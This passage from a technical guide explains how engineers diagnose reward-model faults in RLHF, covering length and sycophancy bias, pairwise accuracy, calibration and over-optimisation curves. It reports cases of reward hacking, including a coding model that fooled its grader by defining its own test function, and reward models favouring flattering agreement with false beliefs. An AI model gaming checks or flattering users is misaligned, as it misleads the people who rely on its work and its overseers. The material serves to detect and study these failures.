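The engineer can test for it by correlating score with length among answers to the same prompt. Mixing prompts can even reverse the sign. If factual questions get short answers with high scores and essay prompts get long answers with low scores, the overall correlation is negative, although the reward model may favour the longer answer to every single prompt. Subtracting each prompt's averages from both the lengths $\ell$ and the scores $r$ solves this. The slope is then

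$$b = \frac{\sum (\ell - \bar\ell_x)(r - \bar r_x)}{\sum (\ell - \bar\ell_x)^2}$$

where the sums cover all answers and $\bar\ell_x$ and $\bar r_x$ are the averages for the answer's prompt. The slope gives a rough estimate of how much of a reward gain comes from length. In the earlier example, the average reward rose from 1.0 to 1.4. If the slope is 0.2 points per 100 tokens and the fine-tuned answers are 150 tokens longer, length would account for 0.3 of the 0.4 points.

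*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines five countable style features, including the number of characters and the number of paragraph breaks, and the same slope can be calculated for each of them.

A positive slope doesn't prove that the reward model is biased, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. Human judgments of the same answers provide a baseline. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models with people on pairs of answers where one had more of a given trait. The reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs and people in 33.7%. For answers with more jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The jargon result would look harmless without the human figure, since the reward models chose the jargon-heavy answer less than half the time.

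The researchers then fine-tuned the reward models on edited examples covering length, jargon and vagueness together. The models' preference for length fell to 45.2%, for jargon to just over 23%, and for vague answers from about 61% to 38.5%. Average RewardBench scores fell by only about 0.9%, so a good benchmark score would not have revealed the original biases.

Length bias may be smaller in newer reward models, whose developers have tried to remove it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) estimated the part of the score related to length in four such models and corrected for it. The corrections were below 10% for shorter responses but reached 20% for long responses in one model. The study also found signs of overcorrection in these models, so the engineer should look for both a preference for long answers and a penalty on them. A policy trained with such a penalty might leave out steps or details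 that the base model included.

### Changing one feature at a time

Correlation can't separate a trait's effect on the score from the effects of other traits that occur with it. For example, a polite answer may also be careful. Paired edits avoid this problem by changing one feature and keeping the rest of the answer the same. The engineer might add a compliment to the user, turn a paragraph into bullet points, add an apology, or repeat a point in different words, and then score both versions.

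Suppose that adding an apology raises the score by 0.3 on average over 200 answers, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in the differences. The 95% confidence interval is 0.22 to 0.38. Whether 0.3 is large depends on how much scores vary among ordinary answers to the same prompt. If their standard deviation is 0.45, an apology moves an average answer above about 75% of the alternatives. That would be a serious bias, even if 0.3 looks negligible next to an overall standard deviation of 2.0.

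If a language model makes the edits, it may also fix errors or change the wording. To control for this, the engineer can have it rewrite the answers without adding the feature, then subtract the resulting change in score from the change measured with the feature. The engineer should also test removal, by deleting apologies from answers that contain them. Some edits change an answer's actual quality; bullet points, for example, help with a list of steps. Raters need to judge a sample of those pairs.

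Testing for flattery requires changing an answer's content, because the harmful form is agreement with a false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tests for this using prompts in which the user states a misconception. The researchers collected answers that agreed with the misconception and answers that corrected it, scored both with public reward models, and centred the scores within each prompt. They then counted the prompts on which the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They conclude that for a significant portion of these prompts, the reward encourages the policy to reinforce the error. The rates were similar across benchmarks and types of reward model.

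The study also compares the highest-scoring answers of each kind, because averages can mislead. If three agreeing answers score 0, 0 and 4 and three correcting answers score 2 each, the correcting answers have the higher average. But best-of-n sampling over all six would pick the agreeing answer that scored 4, and policy optimisation could eventually find it too.

A harder version of the test compares flattering but wrong answers with correct ones. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) used this adversarial test to compare an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with two designed to ignore irrelevant signals. The ordinary model generally had the lowest accuracy on natural examples, especially when the data contained many sycophantic answers. An engineer who finds this bias should therefore look for the same pattern in the preference data before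 changing the architecture.

### Finding biases that nobody thought to test

Paired edits can only test a bias that the engineer already suspects. Saliency methods can help find other possible biases by estimating which parts of the input affect the score most. A simple version for text is to delete one sentence at a time and record how much the score changes. If deleting a closing pleasantry changes the score more than deleting the key step of a proof, the reward model may be giving pleasantries too much weight, which the engineer can then test with paired edits.

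Michaud, Gleave and Russell combined the two methods in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a reward function for a small grid game in which an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square and 0 otherwise. The saliency maps showed that the function's output depended almost entirely on the picture after each move, although locating the goal under the true rule required the picture before the move. They guessed that the function had learned to return 1 whenever no goal is visible, a shortcut that works because the agent covers the goal when it arrives.

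Hand-made pictures confirmed the guess. The function returned about 1 instead of 0 when the picture had no goal, and about 0 instead of 1 when it had two goals and the agent was on one of them. In the Atari game Seaquest, another learned reward function responded mostly to the score display, and removing the display made its output much noisier. These were image-based games, so the study supports the procedure but doesn't show how well saliency works on language reward models.

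Reading the highest-scoring answers is simpler and needs no hypothesis. The engineer should rank answers by their score minus the average score for their prompt. Otherwise the top of the list will mostly contain answers to prompts that tend to get high scores. Twenty answers from each end of the ranking, drawn from both the base and the fine-tuned model, are a reasonable start. A shared opening phrase, a made-up citation or a confident tone is easy to spot this way. It is harder to notice what the high-scoring answers lack, such as a warning that a good answer would include, so it helps to read the lowest-scoring answers too.

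### Which biases the policy can exploit

A biased score does damage only if training leads the policy to exploit it. In the grid game, the flawed reward function gave badly wrong outputs when the researchers added a second goal. Yet even with two goals, policies trained on it did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. The researchers point out that the flawed reward function would have failed if the agent could have reached an object that removes all the goals.

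A language model's opportunity to exploit a reward bias depends on how often the base model already shows the favoured trait. With all else equal, the best policy under the penalised objective multiplies the reference model's odds of a trait by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the extra reward for the trait. With an extra 0.3 points for an apology and $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is $e^6$, or about 400. If the base model apologises in 1% of its answers, the best policy apologises in about 80%, but if the base model apologises once in a million answers, the best policy does so in only 0.04%. Real runs usually stop well short of this optimum, but the calculation shows why a bias that looks small can dominate a run with a weak KL penalty.

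The policy also has to produce the trait during training before the reward can reinforce it. If 1% of answers contain an apology, about 8% of groups of eight answers contain at least one, which is enough for GRPO to learn from. The ten base-model answers per prompt quickly indicate which way the reward will push. If apologies appear in 1% of all answers but in 3% of the top-scoring answers, taking one per prompt, training will probably make them more common. The strongest evidence comes from the fine-tuned model. A trait is a good explanation for the drop if it raises the score in paired edits, is much more common in the fine-tuned model than in the base model, and makes raters judge the answers to be worse.

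*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can redirect the optimisation towards another, and that a correction for length is most likely to interact with sycophancy and expressed confidence. It also cites work in which two methods for reducing length bias both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters preferred the longer answer. After any correction, the engineer should therefore repeat the whole set of edits, including those that showed no bias the first time.

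## Measuring how often the reward model ranks the better answer first

A reward model that overvalues apologies may still rank most pairs of answers correctly. Pairwise accuracy measures how often it does so. For $N$ pairs in which raters preferred answer $y_i^+$ to answer $y_i^-$, it is

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r_\phi(x_i, y_i^+) > r_\phi(x_i, y_i^-)\,\big]$$

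where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Random scores give 50%. Some benchmarks compare one good answer with several bad ones and count a success only if the good answer beats them all. With three bad answers, random scores give 25%, so the two kinds of figure are not comparable.

### Which pairs to use

Accuracy on held-out pairs from the preference data shows whether the reward model learned what its raters preferred, but high accuracy is weak evidence that the reward model ranks the fine-tuned model's answers correctly.

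Public benchmarks make reward models easy to compare, but they may define "better" differently from the fine-tuning run. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write two answers to each of 2,830 questions, one that met the personal requirements of the user who asked and one that avoided them. Human raters gave the second kind of answer 4.3 to 4.7 points out of 5 for general quality but less than 1.5 for meeting the user's requirements. No reward model ranked more than 76% of the pairs correctly in any subject area. The reward models saw no information about the user in the main test, so part of the shortfall reflects missing input.

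The most relevant pairs for explaining a drop in quality are newly sampled responses, one from the base model and one from the fine-tuned model, to prompts from the fine-tuning run.

### Running a fresh test

1. Choose about 400 prompts from the run and sample two answers from each model with the run's sampling settings.
2. Make one pair per prompt. Some pairs should have both answers from the base model, some both from the fine-tuned model, and some one from each.
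3. Show the answers to raters in random order, without the scores or the models' names. Have a second rater judge at least 100 of the pairs independently.
4. Score the answers with the exact reward code from the run.
5. Compute accuracy for each type of pair, each topic and each range of score gaps.

The engineer can pair an answer from the fine-tuned model with one from the base model to test whether the reward model ranks the two models correctly, and can reuse the judgements from the optimization verification test for these pairs. Pairs from a single model are closer to the comparisons used in training, because GRPO and similar methods compare answers that one policy gave to the same prompt.

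The prompts should be a random sample. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, recommends tracking answers that have unusually high reward but weak independent support, and answers on which verifiers disagree. Those answers are worth reading, but adding them to the sample would make the reward model look less accurate than it is.

The standard error of an accuracy $a$ measured on $N$ pairs is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/N}$. For 60% on 400 pairs, it is 2.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 65%. This reward model does better than guessing, but the test can't distinguish a true accuracy of 57% from one of 63%. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points takes about 1,000 pairs.

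Results for single topics are much less certain. With 40 pairs, a score of 60% has an interval from 45% to 74%, using Wilson's formula, which works better than the simple one in small samples. A drop in score between two sets of pairs needs its own interval. If the reward model gets 72% of 400 held-out pairs right and 60% of 400 fresh pairs, the drop is 12 percentage points, with an interval from 5.5 to 18.5.

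### Comparing the reward model with a second judge

Whether 60% accuracy is good depends on how often two human judges agree. If they agree on 62% of pairs, the reward model is about as reliable as a second judge, and the answers are hard to tell apart. If they agree on 85%, the reward model misses differences that people see easily.

Rater errors also lower the measured accuracy. If a rater is right with probability $q$, and the rater's errors are independent of the reward model's, then

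$$\text{measured accuracy} = a\,q + (1-a)(1-q)$$

where $a$ is now the true accuracy. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, the agreement between researchers implied a $q$ of about 84%. With raters like these, even a perfect reward model would measure only 84%, and a measured 60% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 65%. The correction is too generous if the reward model has learned the raters' own mistakes, such as a shared preference for long answers.

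### Calibration

Accuracy ignores the size of the score gap. The reward model's confidence in a ranking is the Bradley-Terry probability $\sigma(d)$ for a gap of $d$ points. A reward model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the pairs where its confidence is 80%. Suppose the fresh test gives these results:

| Average score gap | Pairs | Confidence | Accuracy |
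|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 160 | 56% | 52% |
| 1.0 | 140 | 73% | 61% |
| 2.0 | 100 | 88% | 72% |

Overall accuracy is 60%. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the difference between confidence and accuracy over the groups, weighting each by its number of pairs $n_m$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

Here it is about 10 percentage points. The reward model is overconfident in every group, most of all where the gap is largest.

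Halving every score would lower the confidences to 53%, 62% and 73%, and the calibration error to about 1 point. Accuracy would stay at 60%, because halving doesn't change any ranking. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that the rankings are good. Calibration does matter for the KL penalty, because an overconfident reward model exaggerates differences in reward, which makes the penalty too weak by comparison.

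The Bradley-Terry probability predicts one rater's choice, so the comparison should use individual judgements rather than the majority vote of three raters. Some papers, such as *InfAlign* (2024), use "calibrated" differently, to mean that an answer's score equals its rank among the reference model's answers to the same prompt. Checking this requires no human judgements.

### What happens when the answers become unfamiliar

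An early study of this problem, by LeVine and colleagues, tested one small reward model on pairs of summaries. They translated the prompts, the summaries or both from English into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results:

| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
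| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

In a second experiment, they inserted, deleted or replaced random words. When they changed a few words in the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. When they changed most of the words, confidence fell too, and calibration improved again. Fluent but slightly unfamiliar answers may be more of a problem than nonsense, because the reward model ranks them wrongly with high confidence. Translation and random edits only roughly resemble the changes that fine-tuning causes.

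A year later, *It Takes Two* tested reward models on answers that policies had written. The experimenters trained reward models and policies from LLaMA2-7B on questions and answers from StackExchange. They then collected answers to 1,000 instructions from two policies of different quality and asked annotators which answer they preferred, without revealing which policy had written it. The best reward model's ranking differed from the annotators' preference on 35% of pairs according to the abstract, and on about 40% according to the section on the experiment.

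This corresponds to an accuracy of 60% to 65%. If these annotators were as reliable as Stiennon and colleagues' researchers, the true accuracy would be between 65% and 72%. The two policies had only undergone supervised fine-tuning, so the mismatch existed before reinforcement learning could exploit the reward model.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tracks the reward model's accuracy as the policy trains on a toy task, where the policy picks points on a plane and the true reward is known. The reward model, a network with four hidden units, was accurate for points that the initial policy chose. As the policy shifted to other points, the reward model's accuracy fell quickly, and the true reward rose at first and then declined. A network this small can't fit the true reward everywhere, so the best fit for the initial policy's points fits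 later ones poorly.

Fresh judgements are a safer way to estimate accuracy on the new answers than reweighting old preference pairs. Reweighting could work in principle, by giving more weight to pairs whose answers the policy has made more probable, but a few pairs would get nearly all the weight. When the same researchers used such weights to retrain reward models for language models, they first raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of 22,000 into 1.01.

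*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) measured the calibration of two judges during a run that trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, checking 25,600 of the policy's answers against the answer key. Both judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct, used the same 27-billion-parameter model, and were calibrated the same way on answers from other models. An ordinary judge, which reads the probability from its next-token prediction, had a calibration error of 0.141 on the policy's answers, compared with 0.074 for a judge with a specially trained output layer. Even the better judge became overconfident in a run on problems that the base model mostly failed, giving an average probability of 28% when only 17% of the answers were correct. The researchers' company built the better judge, but the result on hard problems is unfavorable to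 that judge.

### When the preference labels are part of the problem

A reward model can disagree even with the preferences it was trained on. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied this using hh-rlhf, Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared two versions of an open reward model with 435 million parameters, an earlier one trained on three other datasets and a later one trained on those three and hh-rlhf.

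The reward model's agreement with the human labels rose from 57% to 74%, so the later version still scored the rejected answer higher on 26% of the pairs in its training data. The researchers call this share alignment resistance. Both versions scored the rejected answer higher on 18% of pairs, and training turned a correct ranking into a wrong one on the other 8%.

Noisy labels explain some of this. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo judge which answer was more helpful or harmless. It found no difference in 73% of pairs. In the rest, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both versions ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those that both ranked wrongly. GPT-4 Turbo and the tested models may share a bias that people don't have, but the researchers also read pairs themselves and often couldn't tell the answers apart.

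An engineer who finds low accuracy on old preference data should have new raters judge about 100 of the pairs where the reward model disagrees with the original label, without showing them that label. If the new raters often side with the reward model, cleaning the labels will probably help more than using a larger reward model. The wording of the answers also matters. When Revel and colleagues had another model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone with the same meaning, agreement on those pairs was 71%.

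### Does higher accuracy produce a better model?

Large gains in a reward model's accuracy usually improve the policy trained with it. *It Takes Two* combined ten reward models with ten policies, and better reward models generally produced better final models up to a threshold, after which the gains stopped. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found something similar in creative writing, using language models as judges to compare two stories. Training raised the accuracy of one 4-billion-parameter judge from 60.0% to 83.2%, and policies trained with the trained judge reached a higher peak quality than those trained with the untrained one.

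Smaller differences in accuracy are much less informative. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than the most accurate ones. Later experiments support the general point. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that write out their reasoning with judges that give only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every model size, but the verdict-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons.

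That result has some weaknesses. The two types of judge also differed in their training method. A third judge, a verdict-only model with 32 billion parameters, rated the quality of the policies and may have favoured those trained by similar verdict-only judges. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, and measured the gain in a gold reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and that gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Accuracy on pairs from RewardBench 2 was a markedly worse predictor of the gain than accuracy on pairs from the training prompts, which is another reason to test on the run's own prompts.

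The strongest evidence that benchmark scores predict results comes from best-of-n sampling, where *RewardBench 2* found that they do so well. For reinforcement learning, Ma and colleagues report that accuracy on their benchmark predicts the quality of PPO-trained models better than two earlier personalised benchmarks do, with a rank correlation of 0.37 against at most 0.14. But they compared only six reward models, and a rank correlation across six models has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. They point out that each accuracy has a margin of error of only about three points, but that precision doesn't make up for having so few models to correlate.

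Small samples weaken some of the negative results too. *Reward Auditor* (2025) measured how much a reward model's accuracy changed when its inputs were perturbed, and found that this change had a correlation of −0.26 with the trained policy's win rate ($p = 0.47$). That p-value implies a sample of about ten reward models, which is too few to rule out a moderate relationship. A measure based on the whole distribution of the reward model's confidence did predict the win rate.

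### Why some ranking errors do more damage

The mathematics in Shang and colleagues offers an explanation for the weak correlations. In a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients, the push that an answer receives from its own reward is proportional to

$$\pi_\theta(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. An error on an answer that the policy almost never gives has little effect. An error on an answer that scores below average is usually harmless too, because training makes that answer less likely anyway.

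Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose a mediocre answer has a probability of 30% and a reward 0.2 above average, while an excellent answer has a probability of 1% and a reward 0.9 above average. Multiplying probability by reward above average gives 0.06 for the mediocre answer and 0.009 for the excellent one, so the mediocre answer's probability rises almost seven times as fast. This can delay the policy's shift to the excellent answer for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score removes this obstacle.

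The researchers turned this into a harm-aware accuracy, which forgives a ranking error if the worse answer scores below the policy's average for that prompt. A pair counts as correct if

$$r(x, y^-) < \max\big\{r(x, y^+),\ \bar r(x)\big\}$$

If the average score is 2.0 and the better answer scores 1.0 while the worse one scores 1.5, the error doesn't count, because training will discourage both answers. If the worse answer scores 3.0 instead, the error counts. An engineer who has already scored ten base-model answers per prompt can compute this measure without scoring more. It usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain also stayed below 0.4. Ordinary accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are, which Razin and colleagues linked to the speed of training.

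How easily a reward model can be exploited can matter more than its benchmark score. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that RewardBench scores tracked reward model quality overall, but a higher score did not necessarily lead to better chat performance after RLHF. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised the reward largely by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

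An accuracy close to 50% on fresh pairs that judges find easy is strong evidence that the reward model is at fault. A difference between 70% and 73% is a poor reason to replace it. Even an accuracy of 80% doesn't rule out a fault, because fine-tuning may have pushed the model towards the few kinds of answer that the reward model judges badly. The engineer should therefore check accuracy separately among the fine-tuned model's highest-scoring answers.

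### Comparing two reward functions directly

Researchers have also tried to evaluate reward functions without collecting judgements or training a policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) for this purpose in 2020, before reward models for chatbots were common. Judging a reward by the policy it produces can make a bad reward look good. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on this reward chooses A and appears to work. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent chooses C, the worst outcome.

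Computing the distance between a learned reward and a trusted reference takes three steps:

1. Choose a coverage distribution, meaning a broad sample of situations and actions on which to compare the two rewards.
2. Put both rewards into a standard form by removing potential shaping, a type of bonus that cannot change which policy is best.
3. Calculate the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards and convert it into a distance:

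$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. A correlation of 0.6 gives a distance of 0.45. For a reward model that scores whole answers, a simplified version subtracts each prompt's average from both sets of scores and correlates what remains. This correlation ignores the scale of the scores, which matters when the run has a KL penalty.

The researchers prove that optimising the learned reward instead of the reference loses at most an amount proportional to the distance $D$. This bound also grows with a factor $K$, which measures how much more often the optimised policies do something than the coverage distribution does. If the coverage distribution consists of base-model answers and the policy has moved 10 nats from the base model, $K$ is at least 22,000, and the bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

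The larger obstacle is that a ground-truth reward is rarely available outside benchmarks, as the 2020 paper acknowledges. The paper suggests comparing reward models trained with different methods or data and trusting the largest group that agrees, but reward models trained on similar preference data may all share the same length bias. An engineer with a fully trusted reward function would normally train on it, unless it is too slow or expensive. In that case, the engineer can use the correlation to compare it with the reward model on thousands of answers and send the answers on which they disagree most to human raters.

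## Comparing reward and quality across training checkpoints

The optimization verification test compares only the base model and the final model. A run that ends with poor quality may have improved for a while and then got worse, or it may have got worse from the first update. Most training software saves the weights at regular intervals, and evaluating these checkpoints shows which happened and requires no new training.

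### Evaluating the checkpoints

For a run of 1,000 steps, ten evenly spaced checkpoints are usually enough, plus two or three from the first 100 steps in case quality peaks early. The engineer gives the base model and every checkpoint the same few hundred held-out prompts and records:

- the average proxy reward
- the KL divergence from the base model
- quality, according to a measure that played no part in training
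- the average length of the answers and the share that reached the length limit

If the reward is a sum of several terms, each term needs its own curve. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a language model to judge answers and write critiques of them. Part of the reward was for critiques that resembled human ones. Late in a long run, the model began repeating identical critiques. Its critique reward rose while its outcome reward fell, which the total alone could have hidden.

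Human ratings of every checkpoint are expensive, and a second reward model is a cheaper measure of quality. Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes how Anthropic used one in 2022. The researchers split their preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimised the policy against one and scored it with both. Lambert's *Over Optimization* reports that after about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. A gap between the two scores is good evidence of over-optimisation. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence against it, because both reward models learned from the same raters and may share their biases. A reasonable compromise is to score every checkpoint with the second reward model and pay for human ratings of only the highest-scoring checkpoint and the last one.

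Picking the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate from many overstates how good that checkpoint is. A win rate near 50% on 400 prompts has a standard error of 2.5 points. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the best would appear almost 4 points better than it is, on average. The engineer should therefore compare the apparent best checkpoint with the last one on fresh prompts before concluding that quality rose and fell.

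### Reading the curves

In a typical case of over-optimisation, the proxy reward climbs throughout the run while quality rises and then falls. An over-optimised policy, unlike an overfitted one, also earns high rewards on held-out prompts, so Lambert describes over-optimisation as a problem with the metric, not with generalisation.

If quality falls from the first steps while the reward rises, the reward model probably gives higher scores to the worse answers among those the base model already gives. A flipped sign or a strong bias towards a common trait could cause this, and stopping earlier would not help. Quality may also have peaked before the first saved checkpoint, which can be checked by rerunning the first few dozen steps and saving the weights often. If reward and quality both fall from the start, the training loop is the more likely cause.

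If the reward stays flat across checkpoints, the KL divergence from the base model can help explain why. A divergence of exactly zero means that the model being evaluated is still the base model. A small divergence suggests a low learning rate, a strong KL penalty or too little reward variance. If the divergence keeps growing, the updates are changing the policy in ways that don't affect its reward, as would happen if they mostly followed noise.

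A sudden collapse of both reward and quality usually points to a fault in the training loop, because the reward model is correctly giving the damaged answers low scores. A jump in KL divergence at the same step supports this diagnosis, and Lambert notes that a very large divergence can indicate a bug or a broken model. Entropy collapse, in which the policy's answers lose their variety, is another possible cause. The checkpoints just before the collapse are still worth checking, because rising reward and falling quality there would mean the policy was already exploiting the reward.

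### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the rise and fall of quality in a controlled experiment. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project instead. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers with this gold reward model and always labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation.

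They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the answers with both the proxy and the gold reward model. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward below zero therefore means the policy has become worse than the starting model.

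The proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$ as the distance from the starting policy, the gold reward followed two different curves:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model's errors cancel it. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty.) The researchers chose the formulas for their fit to the data and did not derive them from theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt (a divergence of about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning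 probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

### Finding the peak of a curve

The slope of the reinforcement learning curve is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$. Setting it to zero gives the distance and height of the peak:

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\, d^*$$

Gao and colleagues show their fitted coefficients only in graphs, so the values here are illustrative. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.24$, the peak is at $d^* = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, where the KL divergence is about 20 nats, and its height is $0.24 \times 4.48 \approx 1.08$.

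| Distance $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.01 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.08 |
| 6 | 36 | 1.02 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.47 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0.00 |
| 14 | 196 | −0.47 |

The curve is flat around its peak. Any checkpoint between 9 and 36 nats keeps more than 93% of the best gain, so the engineer doesn't need to find the exact maximum.

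The policy falls back to the starting model's quality at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$. For any positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$, this is $e$ times the distance at which quality peaks, and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If a run follows this pattern and its final quality is just below the base model's, its best checkpoint should be about 37% of the way through.

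For best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, with a height of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. One caption in the paper mistakenly gives $\alpha/(2\beta)$, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score. Quality returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak.

The KL divergence at which gold reward peaks doesn't transfer between best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so a limit that suits best-of-n sampling would stop a PPO run much too early. The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

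### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models made the decline gentler. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted all reward model sizes, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as size increased. Small changes in $\beta$ have a large effect on the peak because $\beta$ appears in an exponent. In the worked example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.24 to 0.20 moves the peak from 20 to 55 nats and raises its height from 1.08 to 1.48.

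More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655.

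In a test of only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the larger policy gained less from the same reward model because it started from a higher level. It didn't over-optimise sooner, as quality peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both.

A stronger KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not change the gold reward. The penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same gold reward curve, as ending the run early would. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given KL divergence.

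*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gives a more recent example of a penalty that mainly holds the policy back. The experimenters trained a model on coding tasks with a grader that the model could fool by defining its own test function. Without regularisation, up to 49.8% of its responses did this and gave a wrong solution. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of its level before this training, so most of the benefit of training was lost too.

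### How much KL divergence the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the gain in gold reward over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of gold reward across answers. The fraction $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and represents how well comparisons on one prompt help with another. While $K$ is below the logarithm, moving further from the base model can bring more gains. Once $K$ exceeds it, the data contain too little information to support a higher ceiling, and more optimisation risks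 exploiting the reward model's errors.

The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If $p$ is 0.01, 100,000 comparisons support a budget of about 7.6 nats and a million support about 9.9. That tenfold increase in data adds only 2.3 nats and raises the ceiling on the gain by about 14%. Doubling the data adds only 0.7 nats, so if a run exceeded its budget several times over, collecting twice as many labels of the same kind is unlikely to fix the problem.

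To test the formula, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 answers from a fixed model and found the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve based on $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, but fitted significantly worse for the larger proxies. The pattern also held with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones.

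These fits support the claim that the achievable gain grows slowly. The advice about the KL budget rests more on the theory, which assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside the compared pair, whereas real reward models do generalise to new answers. The experiments also reweighted or selected answers from a fixed model, and did not train a policy or use human preferences. PPO uses more KL divergence for the same gain, and the value of $p$ is unknown, so 7.6 nats is not a sensible limit for a PPO run. The logarithmic relationship is more useful for deciding how much to raise a working limit after collecting more data.

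### Over-optimisation without a reward model

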